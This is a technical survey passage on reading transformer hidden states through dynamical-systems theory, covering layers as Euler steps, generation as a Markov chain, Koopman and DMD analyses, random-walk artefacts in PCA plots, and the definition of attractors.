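# Dynamical-systems interpretations of hidden states in transformer language models

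## Hidden states, and the kinds of dynamical system a transformer forms

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. The network turns each piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers, and revises it many times before making a prediction. These vectors are the model's hidden states. Dynamical systems theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how a system's state changes step by step under a rule, including whether it settles down, repeats itself, or becomes unpredictable. Since a transformer also changes vectors step by step, some researchers describe its hidden states using terms from that theory, such as trajectories through the layers, attractors in the activity, or chaos in the output.

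How much of dynamical-systems theory applies to a transformer depends on what we take as the state and what we count as a step. More than one choice is possible, and different choices lead to different mathematics.

### How a decoder-only transformer works

Almost all current large language models are decoder-only transformers, which produce text from left to right. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards but is also a decoder-only transformer. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics…*, writes out GPT-2 small's computation with every dimension.

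The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. For each token, it looks up a learned vector of 768 numbers, called the embedding, and adds a second learned vector that encodes the token's position in the text, which can be at most 1,024 tokens long. The sum is the hidden state of that position at layer zero.

Twelve blocks follow, each with its own weights. A block has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each part computes an update and adds it to the hidden state. The hidden state is therefore a running sum of the blocks' updates, which researchers call the residual stream.

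Positions exchange information only through attention. An attention head computes three shorter vectors from the hidden state at each position: a query, a key and a value. It scores each position by taking the dot product of that position's key with the current position's query. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, with a mask giving later positions zero weight, and the head outputs the average of the values under those weights. GPT-2 small has twelve heads per block, each working with vectors of 64 numbers, and a further matrix merges their outputs into one update of 768 numbers. The MLP then processes each position separately. It expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back to 768.

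Both parts work on a normalized copy of the residual stream. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scaling and shift. Pakniyat shows that before the scaling and shift, every normalized vector lies on a sphere of radius √768. Doubling a hidden state therefore leaves the next update almost unchanged, but the block adds that update to a hidden state that is now twice as long.

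After the last block the model normalizes the hidden state of the final position once more and multiplies it by a matrix that yields one score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits z into probabilities:

p(j) = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

T is the temperature. Suppose the top token's logit is 2 higher than the next token's. The odds between them are about 7 to 1 at temperature 1, 55 to 1 at temperature 0.5, and less than 3 to 1 at temperature 2. As T approaches zero, decoding becomes "greedy", meaning that it always picks the top token. Otherwise the program picks a token by a random draw. Either way, it appends the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Each such round is called a generation step.

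Because of the causal mask, adding a token at the end doesn't change the hidden states at earlier positions, or their keys and values. Programs therefore store the keys and values in a KV cache and, at each step, compute vectors only for the new position.

### State, time and update rule

A dynamical system consists of a state, a notion of time, and an update rule that turns the present state into the next one. In *Chaos in reason*, a study of language models, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) give the standard definition of a deterministic system as one whose current state uniquely determines its future. By this definition, if two situations agree in some set of numbers but have different futures under the same rule, those numbers are not the whole state.

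The rule x → 0.5x + 1 is a simple example of a dynamical system. Starting at 10, it gives the sequence 10, 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25. Starting at 0, it gives 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75. Each sequence is a trajectory, and both approach 2, which is a fixed point because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. If e = x − 2, the rule becomes e → 0.5e, and the factor 0.5 is called the multiplier. Small disturbances die out when the multiplier is between −1 and 1, and grow when it is above 1 or below −1. For example, x → 1.5x − 1 also has its fixed point at 2, but a trajectory that starts at 2.1 moves away from it, to 2.15 and then 2.225. When x is a vector, the derivative of the rule is a matrix called the Jacobian, and its eigenvalues play the role of the multiplier.

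This system is autonomous, meaning that the rule stays the same at every step. Now let the added number change from step to step without any pattern: 1, then 4, then −2. The system has become non-autonomous. Two trajectories still come together, since every step halves the gap between them, and after twelve steps a gap of 10 has shrunk to about 0.002. But they come together around a moving target, and no resting point exists. So the observation that nearby states converge is weaker than the claim that there is something for them to converge to. (One can make any such system formally autonomous by adding the step number to the state. The step number never repeats, however, so the enlarged system has no fixed point either.)

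If each step of the original rule also adds a random number with standard deviation 1, x never settles at 2. Instead, its probability distribution converges to a stationary distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.15. A stationary distribution is the nearest thing a noisy system has to a fixed point.

### How the concepts reached language models

The physicist John Hopfield brought to prominence the idea that a network computes by settling into a stable state. In 1982 he described a network of on-off units that restores a stored pattern from a damaged copy, and whose updates never increase its energy function. Each stored pattern acts as an attractor, a set of states that the dynamics maps onto itself and that nearby trajectories approach. Neuroscientists adopted the idea to explain how a population of neurons can hold a value, such as the direction of gaze, after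 the signal that set it has gone.

The next step was artificial recurrent networks, each of which reads a text one word at a time and updates a single fixed-length vector h by h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)), where x(t) is the current word. F does not change after training. In 2013 David Sussillo and Omri Barak showed that one can make sense of a trained network by finding its fixed points and approximating F near each of them by a linear rule.

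Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, applied the method to language. They trained four types of recurrent network to decide whether a review was positive or negative, on three collections of reviews. To find fixed points, they set the input x to zero and used an optimizer to search for vectors that F leaves almost unchanged. For each network architecture they found about 500, which lay along a single curve. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state along the curve in one direction, words such as "horrible" pushed it in the other, and neutral words hardly moved it. When started from a random state with no input, a network settled close to a fixed point within a few steps. The position along the curve was thus a running tally of the evidence, and the network classified the review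 according to its final position.

The tally lasts because the multipliers along a few directions are close to 1. In the network trained on Yelp reviews, a disturbance along the slowest direction took around 1,000 tokens to fade, a multiplier of about 0.999, and disturbances along the next two directions took around 100 tokens. For comparison, an average Yelp review is 175 words long. Disturbances along most other directions faded quickly. Later work covered tasks with more than two classes. According to the summary in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), the attracting states in these tasks form a simplex with one dimension fewer than the number of classes, so three classes give a triangle.

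These are probably the cleanest results that dynamical analysis has produced for language-processing networks, and they came from favourable conditions. A single fixed-length vector was the complete state, the same F acted at every word, and the experimenters could set the input to zero and observe how the state evolved. Transformers, which later displaced recurrent networks, meet these conditions only in part, and how closely they do depends on which of their repeated operations one examines.

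### Three maps

| Repeated operation | State | Same rule at every step? | Long-run limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers within one forward pass | Hidden states of all positions | No | No, it stops at the last block |
| Generation of tokens | The token sequence so far | Yes, with chance | Only if the context has a maximum length |
| Looped layers | Hidden states of all positions | Yes, for a given input | Possible, since the loop can run on |

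**Layers.** Write x(ℓ) for the hidden states of all positions after block ℓ. One forward pass is then

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f_ℓ(x(ℓ)), for ℓ = 0, 1, …, L − 1

where f_ℓ stands for everything that the attention and MLP of that block add. The subscript on f matters: each block has its own weights, so the system is non-autonomous, and a vector that one block leaves in place the next may well move. It also ends soon. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, puts the usual number of layers between 6 and about 100.

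Attractors, limit cycles and stationary distributions are defined by what happens as time goes to infinity. A forward pass has finitely many steps, so the classical theorems about them do not apply to it directly, but the mathematics of finitely many steps does. One can multiply the Jacobians of successive blocks to measure how much the whole stack stretches or shrinks a small disturbance, just as twelve halvings shrank the gap in the example above. The equation also has the form of an Euler step, a crude numerical method for solving a differential equation, and this resemblance has drawn many mathematicians to the subject. However, Farid notes that whether a trained residual network approaches a differential equation as it gets deeper depends on its initialization and on how one scales the updates.

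**Generation.** The state s(n) is the sequence of the first n tokens. The model computes logits from s(n), the sampler draws a token y, and appending y to s(n) gives the new state s(n+1). The weights do not change during generation, so the rule is the same at every step, apart from the random draw. The next state depends only on the present state and that draw, so generation is a Markov chain. Because each state is one token longer than the last, the system never returns to an earlier state. Strictly speaking, it therefore has no fixed points or cycles, and the theorems on stationary distributions do not apply. When a model keeps repeating a sentence, the repetition is, in Farid's formulation, a property of the recent tokens and not of the full state.

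Giving the context a maximum length and dropping the oldest token whenever it overflows restores the theorems, because the number of possible states is then finite. Pakniyat proves that with random sampling, the chain has at least one stationary distribution. With greedy decoding, the sequence of states must eventually enter a cycle and repeat it forever, because a deterministic system with finitely many states must revisit one of them and then repeat the same steps.

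This argument does not explain the repetitive loops people see in greedy decoding, although Pakniyat concludes that they follow directly from it. GPT-2 small has about 10^4814 possible full-length contexts, and under the theorem the first repetition could take that many steps. No state can repeat before the context fills up, because until then each state has a different length. Yet Farid observed GPT-2 ending in loops in texts of only 200 tokens, at low temperature, with a window of 1,024. Those loops come from some property of the trained weights, which the counting argument does not take into account.

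Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, prove that with a maximum context of K tokens the stationary distribution is unique, so the prompt makes no difference in the long run. After n steps, the deviation from this distribution is at most (1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1), where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full context to another in K steps. In their toy model with two tokens and a window of three, the chain reached its stationary distribution after 30 steps at temperature 2 and after 300 at temperature 1, but had not reached it after a million at temperature 0.2.

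The bound is too loose to be useful for a real model. The probabilities of all the full contexts that the chain might reach in K steps add up to one, so the smallest can be no larger than one divided by the number of those contexts. For GPT-2 small, ε is therefore at most 10^−4814, whereas Zekri and colleagues set it to 10^−6 when they plotted the bound. The chain could converge faster than the bound requires, but the theorem gives no reason to expect convergence within any text that anyone will generate. Uniqueness also requires that the chain can get from any full context to any other. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives the conditions for simpler n-gram models, which predict from a fixed number of preceding tokens. Every context must be reachable from every other, and the chain must not cycle with a fixed period. Softmax ensures this by giving every token some probability,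 but many deployed systems exclude unlikely tokens before sampling, so the conditions may not hold.

**Looped layers.** Some transformers apply the same block of layers repeatedly before producing a token. With the text held fixed, each repetition applies the same rule, x(k+1) = R(x(k)), and only the computing budget limits the number of repetitions. This is the closest case to a textbook dynamical system. If R multiplies the distance between any two states by at most a fixed factor below one, the contraction mapping theorem guarantees exactly one fixed point and convergence to it from every starting state. Otherwise, the eigenvalues of R's Jacobian at a fixed point still determine whether that point attracts nearby states. Training does not guarantee that R is a contraction or has an attracting fixed point, so these properties have to be measured in each model.

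### What the state is during generation

Many researchers follow the hidden state of the newest token from one generation step to the next and call the sequence of vectors a trajectory. Jaca and colleagues call it the horizontal trajectory, in contrast to the vertical one that a single token follows through the layers. This vector can't be treated as the system's state, as it could in a recurrent network, because it doesn't determine the next vector by itself. The next vector also depends on the earlier tokens, through attention.

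The newest vector after the last block determines the probabilities of the next token, but it is not an input to the hidden state at the next position. Once the sampler has drawn the token, each attention head compares the new query with the keys of all earlier positions and averages their values. Each layer computes those keys and values from the hidden states it receives at the earlier positions. Suppose two stories both end in "and then she turned to" but have a different name 400 tokens back. Their final vectors may be very close, but the texts diverge a few tokens later, when an attention head retrieves the name from the old position.

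The update rule takes in the whole cache. Pakniyat proves that the next cache is a function of the current cache and the new token, and that the logits computed this way exactly equal those from rerunning the full text. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) formulates decoding in the same way, with the cache as the memory state and the final vector as a summary of the current step. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) argue in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* that a transformer is a recurrent network whose state is a table with one row per token, so the state grows with the text.

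Everything in the cache can be recomputed. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, point out that keys and values are fixed functions of the residual stream, and derive that the hidden states at all positions in any one layer determine the output. In the title, "the residual stream" means the vectors at all positions, not just one. In layers with sliding-window attention, which cover only a recent stretch of text, recomputing a key also requires the position within the window. The researchers generated 30 tokens greedily with and without a cache in six models, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, and got identical tokens each time. Their result also holds at layer zero, where the hidden states are just the embeddings. So for given weights, the complete state in generation is the token sequence, and the cache is the same state in a form that is quicker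 to use.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in a standard transformer, two different prompts almost surely have different final vectors at the last position. The exceptions form a set of weights that has zero probability under random initialization, and training by gradient descent does not lead into it. Because the network's components are smooth, the distance between two prompts' vectors is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights of measure zero. The paper rules out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance is not zero. Billions of comparisons in six models found no two prompts with the same vector. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), GPT-2 satisfies all the conditions of the theorem.

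If the last vector identifies the entire prompt, including the name from 400 tokens back, then it determines everything that follows, but only in a weak sense. Getting from the vector to the future would require first decoding the prompt and then running the model on it, which the network never does. Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers the text exactly by trying candidate tokens at one position after another, but it needs the hidden states of all positions. They leave an efficient method for the last vector alone to future work.

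The theorem also concerns exact real numbers. In GPT-2 small, a vector of 768 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most 2^12,288 values, or about 10^3699. The model has about 10^4814 possible full-length contexts, so at that precision some of them must share a final vector, whatever the weights. The paper lists quantization, the rounding of numbers to save memory, as one way collisions can arise. Even where no two vectors coincide, two that differ only in the sixth decimal place may belong to texts that share nothing but their last few words. Nearly all dynamical analysis relies on distances between vectors, so it would treat these two as neighbours.

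The path traced by the newest vector is therefore a projection of the full state's path. Distant states can look close in a projection, just as the shadows of two birds can meet while the birds stay far apart. A hidden vector can return close to an earlier value even though the text has moved on, and two nearly identical vectors can have different continuations. These paths are still worth measuring, and the projection may well preserve the feature of interest. But a path that returns to a region is not enough to establish an attractor. Researchers also have to show that the return comes from the dynamics of the full state.

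### Proved, measured, conjectured

Farid reviews about 200 papers and proposes a scheme for recording how well supported each use of a dynamical concept is. Such a record is useful because there are several maps to consider and much of the evidence comes from simplified systems. His table lists fifteen concepts, from fixed points to conservation laws, and shows what each corresponds to on three "clocks": depth, generation, and training. Training changes the weights, and so changes the rules of the other two. He labels a correspondence "measured" if someone has observed the behaviour in trained networks and "conjectured" if it is plausible but untested, and he uses a question mark where he found no study. On the generation clock, for instance, he labels the correspondence between repetition loops and limit cycles "measured", but he labels the idea that prompts divide into basins of attraction,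 some leading into a loop and others not, "conjectured".

The label "proved" in Farid's table needs the most careful reading, because it means proved for a model of the system, often a transformer with simplified attention, no MLP, or random weights. Pakniyat's theorem about the cache, by contrast, holds for the standard architecture with any weights. Results proved for a simplified model can fail to hold for a trained transformer. For example, mathematicians have proved that tokens under idealized attention gather into clusters as depth grows, and Farid lists this as proved. When he measured GPT-2, the tokens drew together over the layers as predicted with random weights, but not after training.

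## Depth as a flow: trajectories through the layers

Because the residual update x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f_ℓ(x(ℓ)) has the form of an Euler step, many researchers treat depth as continuous time and the hidden state as a point moving along a smooth flow. This is more than a change of notation only if the layers of a trained model meet specific, measurable conditions.

### The residual update as an Euler step

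A differential equation dx/ds = F(x, s) specifies the velocity of a point at position x and time s. Euler's method solves it approximately by holding the velocity constant for a short time h, moving the point, and then computing the velocity again:

x(s + h) = x(s) + h·F(x(s), s)

The solution of dx/ds = −x that starts at x = 1 has the value 0.368 at s = 1. Four Euler steps of length 0.25 give 0.316, and a hundred steps of length 0.01 give 0.366. Each step of length h adds an error proportional to h², and there are 1/h steps, so the total error is proportional to h.

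For a network with L layers, let s = ℓ/L run from 0 to 1 and set h = 1/L. The residual update is then exactly an Euler step for the velocity field F(x, ℓ/L) = L·f_ℓ(x). This is true of every residual network, whatever its weights, because the formula only defines F at the depths where a layer exists. The differential equation is informative only if the updates shrink in proportion to 1/L as networks get deeper and adjacent layers apply nearly the same function, so that F changes smoothly with s.

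E (2017), in *A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems*, used the correspondence to explain the experimental finding that networks with hundreds or thousands of layers train most easily when each layer passes its input on unchanged and adds a small update. The Jacobian of each layer then stays close to the identity matrix, so signals neither vanish nor explode as they pass through the network. E also remarked that fitting the data matters more than solving the equation accurately.

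Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, went further and replaced the stack of layers with a numerical solver. On handwritten digits, their network had a test error of 0.42%, compared with 0.41% for a residual network with almost three times as many parameters. A differential equation can therefore roughly match a residual network's accuracy, at least on an easy task. This result does not show whether an ordinary residual network behaves like a differential equation.

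*Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2019) extended this interpretation to transformers by treating each token as a particle, with attention as the interaction between particles and the MLP as each particle's individual motion. A transformer block applies attention and then the MLP, which numerical analysts call Lie–Trotter splitting. A more accurate scheme, Strang–Marchuk splitting, takes half a step of individual motion, a full step of interaction, and another half step of individual motion. Lu and colleagues built a transformer with this MLP–attention–MLP layer, and it outperformed the standard design on all their tasks with the same number of parameters. The result gives the analogy some support but doesn't confirm it, because they trained each architecture from scratch, so there was no common equation that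 one solved more accurately than the other.

### When a deep network converges to a differential equation

Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, studied networks whose updates carry an explicit factor of 1/L. They proved that the distance between the network's trajectory and the solution of the matching equation is at most

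C·(e^K − 1) / (2KL)

where K limits how strongly the velocity depends on position, and C limits the acceleration along the path. The bound appears to vanish as L grows, but C includes the rate at which the update rule changes with depth. If neighbouring layers differ by a fixed amount, C grows in proportion to L and cancels the gain.

In one of their examples of this failure, each of L layers has a single weight θ, which alternates between 1 and −1 from layer to layer, and adds θ²/L to the state. Starting from 0, the network ends at 1 and the corresponding differential equation ends at 1/3, however many layers there are. The equation gives a smaller result because its weight moves continuously between 1 and −1, passing through values whose squares are less than 1.

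Sander and colleagues proved convergence at rate 1/L for networks with linear updates, provided that the initial loss is small and the initial weights of adjacent layers differ by at most order 1/L. Gradient descent then keeps those weights close. Standard transformers have nonlinear updates, do not start with similar weights in adjacent layers, and have no built-in factor of 1/L in their updates, although Farid notes that several methods for stabilizing their training amount to choosing a step size.

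Experiments on other residual networks suggest that smoothness depends more on design choices than on training. Cohen, Cont and colleagues found in *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks* (2021) that trained networks may approach an ordinary differential equation, a stochastic one, or neither, depending on features such as the smoothness of the activation function. A stochastic limit arises when the updates across L layers have independent parts of size 1/√L, because the sum of these parts stays the same size however deep the network is. Parts of size 1/L would largely cancel. *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (2022) calls the stochastic case the "diffusive regime". In image classifiers, *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (2023) reports that weights that start out equal across layers can stay smooth after training, while independently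 initialized weights do not become smooth. The networks that did not correspond to a differential equation were more accurate.

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) tested both conditions on language models. They measured the angle by which each layer turns the hidden state in Pythia, a family of open models of different depths. The first and last layers turn it by nearly 90 degrees. In the 410-million-parameter model, the middle layers each turn it by about 26 degrees for almost every token. Across the family, this middle angle falls roughly as 1/L, as the first condition requires.

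The second condition seems to fail. In a smooth flow, successive updates point in nearly the same direction, but Liu and colleagues found large angles between neighbouring updates. To interpret these angles, they trained small networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer teacher. When all the teacher's layers shared the same weights, its states followed a smooth path, and the fully trained students' loss fell as 1/L³, where L is the number of layers in the student. When the teacher's layers had independent random weights, its states moved like a random walk, the students' loss fell as 1/L, and the students' neighbouring updates were nearly perpendicular.

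Language models resemble the second case. From about 200 data points on the Chinchilla models, Liu and colleagues estimated that the depth-dependent part of the loss falls as L^(-1.2 ± 0.3). They conclude that most middle layers each make a noisy attempt at much the same transformation, so the shared part of their updates adds up while the errors partly cancel. The loss exponent alone is not enough to show this, because students of the smooth teacher also showed 1/L scaling when undertrained. The angles are stronger evidence, but the small networks used to calibrate them have no attention.

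### Lines of thought

Individual texts can follow jagged paths through the layers, but thousands of these paths together can still show order. Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, cut Henry David Thoreau's *Walden* into 50-token pieces and ran several thousand of them through GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers. They recorded the last token's state after every layer, then computed the principal directions of the cloud of points at each layer, ordered by how much the cloud spreads along them.

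To find out how many directions matter, they kept only the first K after each layer and compared the model's next-token probabilities with the original ones. At K = 256, the discrepancy was about a tenth of that between unrelated texts, so "low-dimensional" here means a quarter of the available dimensions. The directions also rotate from layer to layer, so no single set of 256 would work at every layer.

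Sarfati and colleagues describe the movement from layer t to layer t + τ as a linear map plus a remainder:

x(t+τ) = R(t+τ) Λ(t,τ) R(t)ᵀ x(t) + w(t,τ)

R(t)ᵀ acts first, expressing the state in the principal directions of layer t. Λ then stretches each coordinate by the ratio of the cloud's extents at the two layers, and R(t+τ) rotates the result into the principal directions of the later layer. The remainder w is close to Gaussian, with mean zero and variance α·exp(λ(t+τ)). In GPT-2 medium, λ is about 0.18, so the variance grows by about 20% per layer. A forward pass is deterministic, so this "noise" is whatever the linear map leaves out, including what attention brings in from the other 49 tokens.

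A linear classifier distinguished the extrapolated states from the true ones with only 46% to 61% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. This test is weaker than it looks, because the map lines up the principal directions and rescales the extents. The extrapolated cloud therefore has the same second moments as the true one by construction, even if individual texts land in the wrong places. The error also depended only on the layer being predicted, not on the number of layers crossed. Predicting layer 20 from layer 19 was about as inaccurate as predicting it from layer 10. If small random perturbations accumulated across layers, the shorter prediction would be much better. The continuous stochastic equation that Sarfati and colleagues derive implies less than a fifth of the variance they measured across a single layer. The model captures how the whole cloud deforms but predicts the path of an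 individual text poorly.

In one control, sequences of random tokens followed a path similar to that of real language, though a linear classifier could separate the two at every layer. In another, using an untrained GPT-2, the paths were straight and nearly parallel, and the remainders were far from Gaussian. So the pattern depends on training, but much of the common path does not depend on the text making sense. The same description fitted Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two Llama 3.2 models, except that the last layer of the three newer models departed from it sharply.

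Later work has extended both parts of this account. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) reports that trajectories collapse onto low-dimensional manifolds in every model tested, on commonsense, linguistic and conceptual problems. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) also models drift and noise, but uses one hidden state per sentence and lets the drift switch between regimes. Time in its equation follows a written argument from sentence to sentence, so the equation describes a different system from the one in *Lines of Thought*.

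### Straighter paths across a sentence

Eghbal Hosseini and Evelina Fedorenko (2023) studied the path that hidden states take from word to word within a layer. They reasoned that a straight path is easy to extrapolate, which should help a model predict the next word. At each layer, they measured the angle between successive steps along a sentence's path. In trained models the average angle fell from the first layers to the middle ones, and it fell further in models that predicted text better. Untrained models showed no such effect. Consistent with their reasoning, sentences with straighter paths had lower surprisal under the model, and the model's own continuations had straighter paths than the real continuations.

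The time variable here is position in the text, and each layer has its own trajectory, so straightening is compatible with the sharp turns that Liu and colleagues found between layers. In a space of many dimensions, successive steps of a random walk are at about 90 degrees to each other, and steps between independent random points are at about 120 degrees, so the average angle can fall a long way before a path is close to a straight line. The link with prediction is a correlation and does not show that the model extrapolates along the path.

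### Koopman operators and dynamic mode decomposition

A layer's hidden states are almost a linear function of the previous layer's. In *Your Transformer Is Secretly Linear*, Anton Razzhigaev and colleagues (2024) compared one layer's hidden states with the best linear approximation from the previous layer's and found a similarity of about 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Much of this linearity comes from the residual connection, which copies the old state into the new one. The linearity decreased when they removed that copy and measured only the updates.

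The Koopman operator, which Bernard Koopman introduced in 1931, allows even strongly nonlinear dynamics to be studied with linear algebra. It acts on measurements of the state, g(x), rather than on the state x itself. If the state follows the rule x → F(x), the operator turns the function g(x) into g(F(x)), which is the same measurement made one step later. For example, the rule x → x² for positive x is nonlinear, but the measurement log x obeys a linear rule, because log(x²) = 2·log x, so each step doubles it. The operator is always linear, but in general it acts on an infinite-dimensional space of measurements.

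Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) estimates a finite piece of this operator from data:

1. Record pairs of consecutive states. The first member of each pair becomes a column of a matrix X, and the second becomes the matching column of a matrix Y.
2. Look for the matrix A that brings AX as close as possible to Y.
3. For states of 2,048 numbers, A would have over four million entries. So keep only the r directions that account for most of X, and fit an r × r matrix instead.
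4. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the small matrix. Translated back to the full space, each eigenvector is a mode, a pattern that A only multiplies by its eigenvalue. A pair of complex eigenvalues describes a rotation.

In this basic form the measurements are just the coordinates of the state, so DMD is a linear regression. It recovers the nonlinear dynamics only to the extent that they are close to linear in those coordinates.

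In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) applied DMD to the layers of seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each of the 57 school, university and professional subjects in the MMLU test, they took 100 questions, pooled the transitions from all layers, and fitted a single operator with r = 100. A layer's Jacobian describes that layer near one state, whereas this operator is an average over many states and all depths. Since every block has its own weights, the operator's eigenvalues are not those of any actual layer.

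In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the operator predicted the next layer's state with an average error of 18% of that state's length. On five subjects, Kayal and Dashti compared the operator with a baseline that copies the current state forward unchanged. The baseline's error was 0.245, and the operator's was 0.190. The operator therefore captures some of the transformation, but its error is only about 22% lower than the baseline's.

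The paper's headline result is that the fit explains 0.99 of the variance in the middle layers. Kayal and Dashti define this score as 1 minus the squared relative error, so if a layer changed a state by 10% of its length, copying the state unchanged would also score 0.99. The fit was much worse at the edges of the network, scoring −0.04 for the first transition and 0.73 for the last. The boundary layers also stood out in the angles of Liu and colleagues and the extrapolations of Sarfati and colleagues. Kayal and Dashti also fitted a nonlinear version of DMD, whose error was never below 0.64. This error is much worse than that of copying, so it probably reflects a poor fit and is not evidence that the layers are linear.

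Kayal and Dashti mainly use the operator to compute a "fingerprint" of each subject, the subspace spanned by its 50 strongest modes. In the same Qwen model, the subject with the most similar fingerprint belonged to the same broad category 72% of the time, against 24% by chance. When they split a subject's questions into two halves, the fingerprints of the halves matched each other in 97% of cases. Econometrics and computer security had machine learning among their nearest neighbours, which Kayal and Dashti tentatively attribute to a shared quantitative computation. The fingerprints are reproducible, but they may have little to do with dynamics. Questions on chemistry and history use different words, so their average hidden states might well separate the subjects too. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not compare the fingerprints with average hidden states, or intervene on the modes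 to see whether the model uses them.

### Motion without position

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (August 2026) examines how much information a hidden state's movement carries without its position, using the task of picking the correct answer to a question from several candidates. An earlier detector, Truth as a Trajectory, feeds a small recurrent network only the differences x(ℓ+1) − x(ℓ) for every token and layer. Subtraction removes whatever stays constant from layer to layer, such as wording and topic, which helps the detector carry over to new kinds of question, but it also removes the state from which each update started.

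The researchers restored some of that information in two restricted forms. One was which of 128 learned regions the answer's last state falls in, and the other was the direction, without the length, of the answer's states at six layers. They trained each detector on one of six benchmarks and tested it on the others. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding location raised average accuracy on unseen benchmarks by 7 to 12 points. For example, average accuracy rose from 63.2% to 75.2% when the training data was the science questions of ARC-Challenge. A motion detector four times as wide did not close the gap.

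The researchers conclude that motion "under-determines the computation". This is plainly right for a single layer, since the same update can begin at many different states, but it is less clear for the whole sequence of layers. The differences between successive states add up to x(ℓ) − x(0), so together with the initial embedding they determine every state exactly. The experiment shows that a trained detector does not recover the useful information from the differences alone. This is still a practical reason not to describe a forward pass only by speeds and turning angles, because a flow assigns a velocity to each position.

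### Random walks also draw smooth curves

Papers on hidden-state dynamics often plot trajectories along their first two or three principal components, the directions in which the recorded points vary most. The curves tend to be smooth, which makes them look like the orbits of a simple system.

Joseph Antognini and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2018) derived the results of principal component analysis for a random walk in a very high-dimensional space, where each step goes in an independent random direction. The share of variance along the k-th component is proportional to 1/k², so the first component captures about 61% and the first two capture 76%. The walk traces half a cosine wave along the first component, a full wave along the second, and a wave and a half along the third. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. Points close together in time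 share most of their past steps, so the plot mostly shows the slowest changes, which account for most of the variance.

Even a short random walk shows this effect. In a walk of 24 points, one for each layer of GPT-2 medium, the first four components capture about 87% of the variance. *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025), which models text generation as movement on a manifold, classifies trajectories as low-dimensional if the leading components capture more than 85% of their variance. A single random walk meets this criterion with four components.

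Maxwell Shinn (2023) showed that the problem is more general, and called the spurious patterns "phantom oscillations". Data that are smooth, or that consist of one pattern shifted in time, can have oscillating principal components even if nothing in the data oscillates. Ordinary cross-validation does not detect them, because fresh data from the same process produce the same components. This objection does not apply to the estimate of 256 dimensions by Sarfati and colleagues, because they computed their directions across texts at each layer, not along a path, and judged them by their effect on the model's predictions.

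Each kind of evidence for a flow therefore has a null model, a simpler process that could produce the same observation and that a claim of flow has to beat:

| Observation | Null model |
|---|---|
| A linear map predicts the next layer's state | Copying the current state forward |
| The path looks smooth and low-dimensional | A random walk with the same number of steps and the same step lengths |
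| Different texts follow a common path | Random tokens, and an untrained network of the same design |
| A stochastic equation reproduces the cloud of states | A map that matches the cloud's shape but mixes up the texts |
| Fitted modes distinguish topics | The average hidden state of each topic |

All these comparisons should use held-out texts. Shuffling the layers is too weak a control because it destroys continuity, which a random walk also has.

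A model could beat every one of these and still not follow a differential equation. A more direct test is to replace each layer with two layers that each take half the step, giving the new layers weights midway between their neighbours'. If the layers approximate a smooth flow, the output should hardly change. In the alternating example of Sander and colleagues, it drops from 1 to 1/2. Even a smooth flow need not correct a state displaced from its trajectory. Testing whether layers do so requires displacing the state, as researchers have done by perturbing and rotating hidden states in Llama models.

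## Attractors, basins and the Hopfield reading of attention

In dynamical systems theory, an attractor is a set of states to which displaced trajectories return. Mathematicians have never settled on a single definition, and Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, compared several and found no agreement on which was most useful. According to the lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001), a group of evolutionary biologists objected to the word because to them it implied a purposeful mechanism controlling evolution. In mathematics, it describes only where typical trajectories go and does not imply that anything pulls them there.

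### The definition, clause by clause

Let f be the update rule and A a set of states. Most definitions place three requirements on A.

The first is invariance, which means that f maps A exactly onto itself. Under the rule x → x/2, every trajectory ends up inside the interval from −1 to 1, but the rule maps that interval onto the smaller one from −½ to ½. The attractor is therefore the single point 0 rather than the interval.

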